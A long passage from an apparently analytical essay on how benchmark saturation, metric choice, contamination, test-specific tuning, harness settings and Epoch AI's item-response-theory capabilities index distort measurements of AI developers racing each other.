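The final scores are also too imprecise to measure the gap between developers. OpenAI's results table, as the software company Vellum reproduces it, gives Astra 97.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 87.8%. These percentages match 40 and 36 correct answers out of 41. If α were 0.2, Astra would be 8.6 index points ahead. One more mistake would cut its lead to 5.0 points, while one fewer would give it a perfect score, which has an infinite logit and would make the lead infinite.

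ARC-AGI-3 stayed difficult for even less time. When it came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored below 1%, and six months later Astra got the 62.7% and 99.9% described above. For mathematics, Epoch AI has moved on to problems that no human had solved. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 of them, all open as of August 2026, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. Scores on a harder test start further from the ceiling but nearer the floor. Ho and colleagues think they have somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most of the scores they had were on the flat bottom of the curve.

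*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on saturation, covering 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, it divides the gap between the best and fifth-best AI models by the gap's standard error to get R, then computes a saturation index, exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. The highly saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant.

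The count of 29 depends heavily on one assumption. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of tasks with its square root when they calculated the noise. When they used the full number, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category out of five. They also found that benchmarks with more tasks were less saturated. The formula partly produces this result, because more tasks mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index.

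Keeping the test set private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed an effect. Secrecy alone fails to prevent saturation, which is unsurprising. In the example race, the scores bunch together at the top even though neither developer has seen the answers.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

The distortion described so far is gradual. Researchers have also debated whether scoring rules can make steady progress look like a sudden leap, which in a race would look like one developer pulling away from the others.

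*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collected tasks on which AI models performed almost at random until they reached a certain size and then did much better. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) answered that the scoring rule could produce this pattern. Suppose a model must add two numbers and gets a point only if every digit of the answer is right. If it gets each of L digits right with probability p, and errors are independent, its accuracy is p^L. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, accuracy on five-digit answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls in equal steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

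Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the scoring method caused the apparent jump in the GPT-3 family's arithmetic ability. The jump disappeared when they scored the same outputs by the number of digits that needed correcting. A larger test also partly removed it, by showing that small models scored slightly above chance rather than zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

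A threshold on a single task can create a real break in the score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a benchmark records 0 until a smoothly rising hidden score passes a threshold, and 1 afterward. Averaging over many tasks with different thresholds smooths the result into something like the logistic curve. However, a metric on which progress looks even does not necessarily have equal units. Counting wrong digits makes p look linear, but there is no independent reason to think capability is linear in p.

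Later work found jumps that a change of metric does not remove. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 language models and compared their test results with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On the exam benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The probability the models gave to the correct answer, a continuous measure, began to improve at the same point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also reports jumps that remain after the metric changes, on tasks including modular arithmetic and French–English translation.

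In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) qualified the earlier argument themselves. They traced how multiple-choice scores are calculated, from the log-probability of the right answer to the final score, and measured how closely the result at each stage correlated with computing power. On ARC Challenge, a science benchmark unrelated to ARC-AGI, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first stage, but for only 40% once the right answer was compared with the wrong options. Using the Brier score, a continuous metric that had removed jumps in the 2023 paper, did not restore the correlation. A model's score depends on how much probability it gives to the few wrong options listed, and this fluctuates as models grow.

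Luck in training also seems to cause some jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small AI models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of successes and one of failures. As size increased, the most common result jumped, while the average and the share of successes mostly rose gradually. They then reset the last layers of a small Qwen language model 80 times and retrained it on data that was 10% MMLU questions. Some copies stayed near 0% because they failed to answer in the right format, while others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy.

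These experiments used small or partly retrained models, because repeating a large training run many times is too expensive. For the same reason, a developer at the frontier is unlikely to know whether its latest model did well by chance. If the clusters also occur in frontier models, two developers with identical resources and methods could get very different scores on a new skill. In a race equation without a random term, that difference would have to come from something one of them did.

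## Contamination and scores shaped by the race itself

A developer can raise its score on a benchmark without making its AI model any better at the work the benchmark stands for. A race model can allow for this by treating the published score, X, as an observation with an error in it:

X = x + b

Here x is the AI model's true performance, the score it would get on fresh tasks of the same kind under standard conditions, and b is a bias. This b is not the fatigue constant in Richardson's second equation. Contamination, meaning that the test's tasks or answers were in the training data, adds to b. So do training aimed at a particular test, a favourable test set-up and selective reporting.

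A bias b that is the same for every rival and constant over time only shifts the zero of the scale, which affects Richardson's grievance term but not his stability test. If b grows over time, it looks like progress, and if it is larger for one rival, it looks like a lead.

Selective reporting can bias scores slightly even when every test is honest, because scores vary by chance. If a developer tests five equally good versions of its AI model on 1,000 questions, and each has an expected score of about 85%, publishing only the best result overstates performance by up to 1.3 percentage points on average. Head-to-head ratings and task-length tests are vulnerable to similar problems, such as selective submission and cheating.

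### A reaction that exists only in the scores

The most awkward case for a race model is a bias that responds to the rival. Suppose that two developers make no progress at all, so their true performance stays constant. Each tunes its AI model to the benchmark, and tunes harder the higher its rival's published score, Y. Old tuning gradually loses its effect, perhaps because the benchmark's owners replace some of the tasks. For the first developer,

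db/dt = cY − wb

where c is the strength of the tuning response and w is the rate at which old tuning wears off. Since x is constant, X changes exactly as fast as b. Replacing b with X − x gives

dX/dt = cY − wX + wx

This is Richardson's equation, with c as the reaction constant, w as the fatigue constant and wx as the grievance term. If both developers' true performance is 40%, c is 0.1 and w is 0.5 per year, their published scores rise from 40% to 43.3% after one year and 45.5% after two, and eventually settle at 50%. If the two started from different scores, a researcher could estimate both constants precisely and would conclude that each developer's capability responds to the other's, even though neither developer's capability has changed.

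The same thing happens if true performance grows at a steady rate. The constant term then drifts upwards, but the estimated reaction is still c, and all of it comes from tuning. More scores from the same benchmark would not help distinguish a real race from a tuning race, because both can produce the same X and Y. That requires separate evidence about b.

### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. An AI model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, which led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures came from the AI models or the tasks.

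OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the description did not specify, such as a function's name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

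These percentages apply only to the hard problems that OpenAI chose to audit. About 82 of those are faulty, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. If no AI model could pass them, scores could not exceed about 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning named the parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the benchmark's entire gain in those six months. GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the solutions, but contamination can evidently raise a score above the ceiling that faulty tasks would otherwise impose, which makes that ceiling even harder to estimate and correct for.

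OpenAI also had GPT-5 try to extract memorised material from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to try different prompts. Another AI model graded how much task-specific detail the responses contained, and a further check looked for cases where GPT-5 had given the answer away. All three models reproduced the original fix or word-for-word details of some problems. For one problem, Gemini 3 Flash did so from the identification number alone. The audit is good evidence that models from three rival developers had been trained on some of the test. Because OpenAI published examples but no rates, it provides almost no evidence about which model had been trained on the most.

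OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark in which it had found less contamination. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. The pass rate of frontier models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of these tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

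Some tests in SWE-bench Pro are so strict that they fail correct work, which lowers scores, while others check too little and pass incomplete work, which raises them. The engineers considered checking too little the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, which leaves about 25% with other faults. An AI model that scores 80.3% must be passing some of that 25%, because the remaining tasks make up only about 75% of the benchmark. Possible explanations are good guesses, familiarity with the project's conventions or earlier exposure to the solution, and the audit includes no estimate of how much each contributes.

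### Training for a type of test

An AI model can also do better than expected without having seen any test questions. Developers can use what they know about a type of test when they decide how to train a model, for example by adding question-and-answer material to the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

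Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, AI models not yet trained as chatbots, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of computing power, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. They then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematical examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a percentage point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained the most, and some of them had previously scored no better than guessing.

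Two more experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers gave the extra training only to copies of the older models. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the originals, about as large a gap as the one between old and new models. The second experiment used ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In the usual format, which counts the completion the AI model assigns the highest probability as its answer, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed four options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, newer models had a large lead. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats, so it seems likely that the newer models were just better at multiple-choice questions.

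A race model fitted to the raw scores would have shown developers getting much more out of each unit of computing power from late 2023. After equal training, the improvement was modest at most. The extra training also reduced some of the sudden jumps discussed in the previous section, including those on MMLU that remain after a change of metric. This correction requires access to the AI models' internals or a fine-tuning service, and rivals at the frontier are unlikely to give each other's testers either on equal terms.

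Whether skill at a type of test belongs in b or in x depends on what the race is about. Familiarity with multiple-choice questions is of little use outside exams. Training on realistic programming tasks may both raise a coding score and make the AI model more useful to programmers, in which case part of the gain in score reflects real capability.

### Rewriting the questions

Searching the training data for test questions can miss contamination. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that an AI model's training data may include a question word for word, a paraphrase of it, its source document or a later discussion of the benchmark, and that each inflates scores to a different degree. A search for matching text misses paraphrases, and developers usually keep the data private.

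An alternative is to rewrite each question without changing the skill it requires. An AI model that has memorised the original should do worse on the new version. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, applied this test to existing results for ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU. Because rewriting can make a question harder even for AI models that haven't memorised the original, they compared each AI model's drop in score with that of a clean reference model. On HellaSwag, the scores of clean models dropped by about 21 percentage points.

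Xiao and Cheng first checked the method on AI models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Models trained on the test questions showed an average excess drop of 18.7 percentage points, or 6.2 after a single pass through the questions, while two models trained only on legitimate material showed none. They then examined 47 publicly released AI models. The rankings on the original and rewritten questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Of 188 combinations of model and benchmark, only three showed unusual contamination on both the rewritten questions and a separate set of newly written ones. The largest was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, with an excess of 16.4 points.

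This is good evidence that contamination did not greatly change the ranking of these AI models. But the sample consists of older open models, and Xiao and Cheng point out that their method cannot detect contamination that affects every AI model equally. A developer could also evade the method by training on paraphrases. The models deliberately contaminated with paraphrases showed no excess drop, although the newly written questions did reveal their contamination.

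A race equation also requires accurate gaps between scores, not just the correct order. Suppose a leader would score 80% on fresh questions and a follower 60%, and each has memorised a random fifth of the test. The leader gains a fifth of the 20% it would have got wrong, and the follower gains a fifth of its 40%, so their scores become 84% and 68%. Equal contamination leaves the order unchanged but shrinks the gap from 20 points to 16.

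Small biases can matter too. Xiao and Cheng estimate that their test can detect an excess of 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. In the previous section's example race, a bias that moves a score from 90% to 95% would add 3.7 index points, most of the 5-point gap between the two rivals.

The central assumption that a lower score on rewritten questions indicates memorisation is only partly right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) observes that AI models often answer a paraphrase correctly after failing the original, and attributes this to sensitivity to wording and inconsistent retrieval of knowledge. Some apparent contamination may therefore be ordinary inconsistency in the models' answers.

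### Benchmarks that developers do and do not report

If tuning is common, AI models should look more capable on the benchmarks that developers advertise than on others. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect in Epoch AI's data. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had ever published a score on it, and limited the comparison to benchmarks created since 2024 so that the two groups would be about equally difficult. This left nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten others.

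They estimated each AI model's capability separately from each group of benchmarks. To put both estimates on the same scale, they included one benchmark in both groups as an anchor, with a fixed difficulty and slope. They then repeated the calculation with different anchors. On average, estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences at least as large, with p-values between 0.1 and 0.37 depending on the anchor.

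Ho and colleagues describe 0.12 units as a sixth of a year's progress, which fits their estimate of 0.69 units a year since April 2024. At their longer-run rate of 0.55, it would be about two and a half months' progress. The difference is small compared with several years of progress, which is evidence against developers having made most of their gains by tuning for advertised benchmarks. It matters more in a study of the gap between rivals, because the ten best AI models in the data were all within about 0.2 units of one another.

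The test could also have missed an effect. With only 19 benchmarks, a p-value above 0.1 is weak evidence that there is none. A developer that trains for coding or mathematics in general may also improve on unreported benchmarks, which would hide the difference between them and the reported ones. An average over all AI models does not show whether one developer tunes more than another.

The test can also barely detect tuning that helps all AI models equally, though it can detect tuning that helps some more than others. Suppose that tuning raised every model's effective capability by the same amount on all the reported benchmarks. In the logistic curve, σ(α(C − D)), adding an amount to capability C has the same effect on the score as subtracting it from difficulty D. The anchor's difficulty is fixed, but its scores are the same in both groups, so the fit would assign lower difficulties to the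 other reported benchmarks and leave the capability estimates almost unchanged.

### One AI model, two scores

So far x has been the score under standard conditions, but sometimes there is no obvious standard. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 using two different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the AI model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories (compaction). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings.

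| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. A bigger budget doesn't explain the higher score, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

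No fixed correction converts one column into the other, because the difference is about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. A score therefore describes an AI model in a particular set-up, and a race model has to use the same set-up for both rivals and over time. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair comparison between developers. The adapter score measures how well an AI model works with the features its developer designed for it, which is probably closer to what customers get.

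The adapter results followed a dispute about an earlier score. GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of Astra, had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the AI model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that these settings match how people use its products.

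In this documented case, OpenAI's reaction to a published score changed the measurement but not the AI model, so a researcher who saw only the two public-task scores could easily mistake the difference between them for rapid progress. The case does not confirm the tuning equation above, because OpenAI was responding to its own low score and not to a rival's high one. None of the studies in this section tests whether developers tune harder when a rival pulls ahead.

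Many readers of the launch coverage probably made that mistake. TNW reports that the comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in its own coverage, although the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the gain was about 55 points instead of 92.

### What rivals can see

A misleading score can still have real effects if rivals believe it. Richardson's reaction term describes how one side responds to the other, and people can respond only to what they know or think they know. This suggests writing the equation with two kinds of capability:

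dx/dt = kŶ − ax + g

Here x is the first developer's actual capability and Ŷ is the capability it believes its rival has. If Ŷ equals the rival's actual capability plus a bias b, the bias adds kb to the first developer's rate of progress. In the stable example at the start, with k = 0.3, a = 0.5 and g = 4, both sides settled at 20. If inflated scores now lead each side to overestimate the other by 2 units, both settle at 23, so actual capability rises by 3 units, more than the overestimate.

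A public score may therefore be a good choice for the reaction term even when it measures capability badly. A researcher explaining how companies or governments reacted to Astra's launch might do better with the 99.9% that circulated than with the more comparable 62.7%. But a developer's own costs, and the risk of disaster in a model such as Fudenberg and Koh's, depend on what its AI can actually do. Using one series of scores for every term assumes that perceived and actual capability are the same.

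Developers keep new AI models private for a time before releasing them, so even accurate public scores describe past capability. If a developer gains 15 index points a year and releases each model six months after building it, its public score is about 7.5 points below its internal capability. At the same rate of progress, two developers with identical internal capability would appear 7.5 points apart if one waited two months to release and the other waited eight.

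The error from secrecy usually has the opposite sign to the error from contamination, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel. It grows with a developer's speed, so public scores would understate capability most during an acceleration, when the developer's rivals most need an accurate measure. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh find that such a delay makes it harder for firms to sustain pacing, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

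## How many benchmarks are joined into one index

Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, but an AI race lasts longer. A researcher who wants a single capability series for the whole race therefore has to join several benchmarks of different difficulty. Schools have a similar problem when they compare pupils who sat different exams. The usual solution is item response theory, a family of statistical models of how people answer individual test questions.

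### Starting from a single question

In the simplest of these models, a pupil of ability C answers a question of difficulty D correctly with probability σ(C − D), where σ is the logistic curve. A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two raise it to 88%. The odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(C − D), so each extra unit of ability multiplies them by about 2.72.

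If Ann's ability is one unit higher than Ben's, her odds of answering correctly are 2.72 times his on every question, because the question's difficulty cancels out of the ratio. Likewise, if one question is one unit easier than another, every pupil's odds on it are 2.72 times as high, because the pupil's ability cancels out. We can therefore use the results of pupils who took both of two exam papers to work out how much harder one paper is than the other, and then compare a pupil who took only the first with one who took only the second.

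Questions also differ in how sharply they separate strong pupils from weak ones. The two-parameter model represents this with a slope α, called the discrimination, which varies between questions. The probability of a correct answer becomes σ(α(C − D)), so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by e^α. A statistician therefore needs to know the slopes before comparing pupils.

One answer gives α²p(1 − p) of information about ability, where α is the question's slope and p is the chance of a correct answer. With a slope of 1, this is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 98%, so it takes about 13 questions at 98% to learn as much as from one at 50%. Statisticians call the plot of this quantity against ability the item information curve, and *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* draws a similar curve for AI benchmarks using the standard error.

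Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer estimates them all together by searching for the values that best fit the recorded answers.

### Treating a benchmark as one question

Ho and colleagues apply the two-parameter model to AI but treat each benchmark as one large question, so their curve, σ(α(C − D)), is the fraction of tasks solved instead of the chance of one correct answer. They used whole benchmarks because results for individual questions are often unavailable and because they wanted to cover a wide variety of tasks.

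Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself, with a consistent set-up, and collected the other scores from sources whose set-ups differ. Ho and colleagues dropped any AI model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since such a model does little to connect the benchmarks and is itself hard to place. This left 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores are missing.

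The fit estimates 255 numbers: one capability for each AI model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted scores. It also penalises large values slightly, a technique called regularisation. Without a penalty, an AI model that scored 100% on every test it took would have infinite capability.

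No amount of data can determine two of the 255 numbers. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves each C − D, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Stevens allowed these changes of zero and unit on an interval scale, although whether the index's intervals are really equal also depends on the assumed curve.

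Ho and colleagues fix the scale's zero and unit by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, to 0 and its slope to 1. This leaves 253 unknowns, with about five scores for each unknown. An AI model with a capability of zero should then score 50% on WinoGrande. But WinoGrande's questions have two options, so random guessing also gives 50%, and the curve does not account for guessing. Zero on this scale therefore does not mean that an AI model has no capability.

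The public index instead uses two AI models as anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and places them 20 points apart. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, these models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on that scale equals roughly 24 index points.

### Placing Llama 2 and GPT-5 on one scale

Real scores show how a join works. An early edition of Epoch AI's data includes these results on GSM8K, the school-level test, and OTIS Mock AIME, the competition-level one:

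| AI model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | – | 87% |

Llama 2-70B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but GPT-4o mini took both. Suppose that both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2 per index point. The distance between two AI models that took the same test is the difference between their logits, divided by the slope:

GPT-4o mini above Llama 2-70B: (2.31 − 0.85)/0.2 = 7.3 points

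GPT-5 above GPT-4o mini: (1.90 + 2.59)/0.2 = 22.4 points

If GPT-5 is at 150, GPT-4o mini is at 127.6 and Llama 2-70B is at 120.2, about 30 points below GPT-5. The difficulties of GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME are 116.0 and 140.5 on the same scale. Epoch AI published values of 126.1 for GPT-4o mini and 116.8 for Llama 2-70B, which put Llama 2-70B about 33 points below GPT-5.

The example works only because the slopes were given. If OTIS Mock AIME had a slope of 0.3, GPT-5 would be 15 points above GPT-4o mini instead of 22. Estimating the slopes from the data requires more AI models that took both tests, and the early edition has only five. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, so they were near the flat parts of both curves.

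GPT-5's lead over Llama 2-70B also depends on which AI model connects the tests. It is about 40 points using the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the harder test. Across the five possible connections, the lead ranges from 29 to 40 points. Rounding explains some of this variation, since a score printed as 1% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, a range of 5.5 points at this slope. GPT-4 also did slightly better than GPT-4o mini on GSM8K but worse on the harder test, so giving each model a single capability value cannot fit all four scores exactly.

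The actual index is much less fragile than this because it uses many benchmarks instead of one pair. Its early edition had 39, including many of intermediate difficulty, and each AI model's position is a compromise between all its scores.

### Growth and fit

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of frontier AI models grew by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That yearly gain is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or about 13 index points. The fit uses no information about release dates or computing power, so the roughly straight line over time is not built into it. In a later edition of the index, Epoch AI puts growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

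The fitted curve explains about 86% of the variance in scores. Its typical error is about 10 percentage points, which is large compared with the differences that developers advertise. The predictions are better for benchmarks with more data, explaining an average of 71% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. Some of the errors come from AI models that specialise, for instance in coding.

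To test whether the growth rate depended on a few benchmarks, Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, each time removing a random selection of benchmarks. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark as the anchor also changed the estimates very little, as expected, since a new anchor only relabels the scale, apart from small effects of the penalty.

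The starting date made more difference. The main analysis covers data from 2023 onwards, and adding about 100 earlier entries lowers estimated growth to 0.42 units a year, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46 that barely overlaps the original one. Progress may have been slower before 2023, or the few early AI models may share too few benchmarks with later ones to be placed accurately. A race model that assumes a constant growth rate would give different forecasts depending on when the data series began.

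Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the growth rate. The best-fitting break is in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In simulations with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations where there was none, with a range of 14% to 54%. A break found this way therefore needs support from other evidence before anyone builds it into an equation.

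### How the public index is calculated now

The public version has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. This fit produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best estimate. The curve is the same, but each benchmark now has its own noise level. The noise is greatest when the expected score is 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. An AI model qualifies for the index only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. If it qualifies, all its scores count.

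This rule deals with part of the problem in the GSM8K example, because every AI model must have some scores on the steep part of a curve. But those scores may not be on benchmarks that connect the model to distant rivals. The slopes also still vary a great deal. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, an AI model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08.

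After each fit, Epoch AI shifts and rescales the results so that the two anchor models keep their fixed values. The anchors therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other AI model describes its position relative to them. In the September 2026 edition, the 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scores very close to GPT-5. It is 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.5, and almost 18 points wide for LLaMA-7B, which scores 96.0.

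The frontier has been moving away from the anchors, which is a problem for race models because they are usually most concerned with the frontier. AI models at the frontier share some of the uncertainty in their scores. For example, if the estimated distance between the anchors is too small before the scale is stretched, every AI model above 150 will score too high. Two leading AI models can therefore have heavily overlapping intervals even if their order is fairly certain. To measure that certainty, a researcher needs the joint results of the fit, not just the published intervals. Epoch AI's *Overview* links to public code, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

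### Where the joins are weak

Old and new AI models are rarely tested on the same benchmarks. Developers stop reporting a benchmark once it is saturated, and older AI models score close to zero on its replacements. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent extension of the index, found that the eight benchmarks most typical of older question-answering had last been run on AI models from mid-2024 or earlier. Comparing those AI models with today's requires a chain of comparisons through other models, and each link adds error. If the links have independent errors of equal size, a chain of four has twice the error of a single link.

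The Lab's own table was only 6% full, partly because it counted each reasoning-effort setting separately. When the Lab tried to estimate four skills for each AI model instead of one, repeated runs gave different estimates that fitted the scores equally well. The Lab had to add assumptions, including that a new release in a family is probably better than the last. This assumption is reasonable for describing AI models with few scores. But if a researcher used the resulting values to estimate how fast developers progress, some of the estimated progress would come from the assumption itself. Epoch AI's own index does not use this assumption.

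The newest benchmarks are hard to place for a different reason, which is that very low scores barely separate a test's difficulty from its slope. Suppose that every AI model scores about 2% on a new test. The logit of 2% is −3.9, so α(C − D) is about −3.9. If the slope α is 0.2, the test is 19 points above the AI models, and if it is 0.1, the test is 39 points above them. The scores fit both cases almost equally well. This ambiguity would explain why the difficulties of the newest benchmarks are overestimated, as Ho and colleagues suspect they are.

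If a test's difficulty is overestimated, the first developer whose new AI model scores well on it gets too much credit. Its lead would look too large until more AI models took the test and the fit corrected the difficulty. The correction should be quick if the new AI model also took other informative tests, and slow if those were all saturated.

Using whole benchmarks creates a weighting problem. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, but in the least-squares fit its average counts as one score, just like the average on a test of 50 problems. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, although the answers would be the same. Suppose an AI model has four scores, three of which imply a capability of 140 and one 150. If all count equally, its capability is about 142.5. Splitting the fourth benchmark in two raises this to 144. The current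 index uses separate noise levels, which let the fit give less weight to erratic benchmarks, but two halves of a benchmark would still count as two pieces of evidence.

Because some scores come from developers, selective reporting further biases the index. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running tests itself and by using independent leaderboards that publish both good and bad results. It also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, tune more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index understates the gap between open-weight and proprietary AI models.

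### When past values change

Because all the values in the index are estimated together, adding a new AI model can change the values of old ones. Its scores alter the estimated difficulties and slopes of the benchmarks it took, and these in turn alter the estimated capability of every other AI model that took them. Epoch AI warns that an AI model's value may shift slightly even when its own data have not changed. Epoch AI also warns that it may revisit the two anchors.

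The revisions are small compared with the range of the index but not compared with the gaps between rivals. In the early edition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 142.5 at best, 7.5 points below GPT-5. In the September 2026 edition it scores 146.9, and the gap is 3.1 points, although neither AI model changed. The gap narrowed partly because of refitting and partly because the early edition gave separate values for different reasoning settings, while the index now combines an AI model's best score on each benchmark. Llama 2-70B, which has no such settings, still fell by 3.3 points between the editions.

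Growth rates can change even more, because they depend on differences between nearby values. The next table compares successive OpenAI models, using each model's highest value in the early edition.

| Step | Early edition | September 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| o1 to o3 (120 days) | 3.4 points, or 10 a year | 4.4 points, or 13 a year |
| o3 to GPT-5 (113 days) | 5.8 points, or 19 a year | 2.9 points, or 9 a year |

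OpenAI's progress almost doubled in speed in the early edition but slowed by about a third in the later one. Anyone who fitted an equation to these three AI models would have found acceleration before the revision and deceleration after it. Three models are far too few for a serious estimate, and o3's 90% interval in the later edition is more than 3 index points wide, but a study of how one developer reacts to another often has few releases to work with.

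Errors in the index can also create a pattern of their own. Richardson plotted yearly increases against levels. If an AI model's value is too high by chance, its level looks high and the increase to the next model looks small. This pulls the slope of the plot downwards, which looks like fatigue. If capability really grows at a constant rate and the errors are independent, the expected slope in a long series is

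−v/(V + v)

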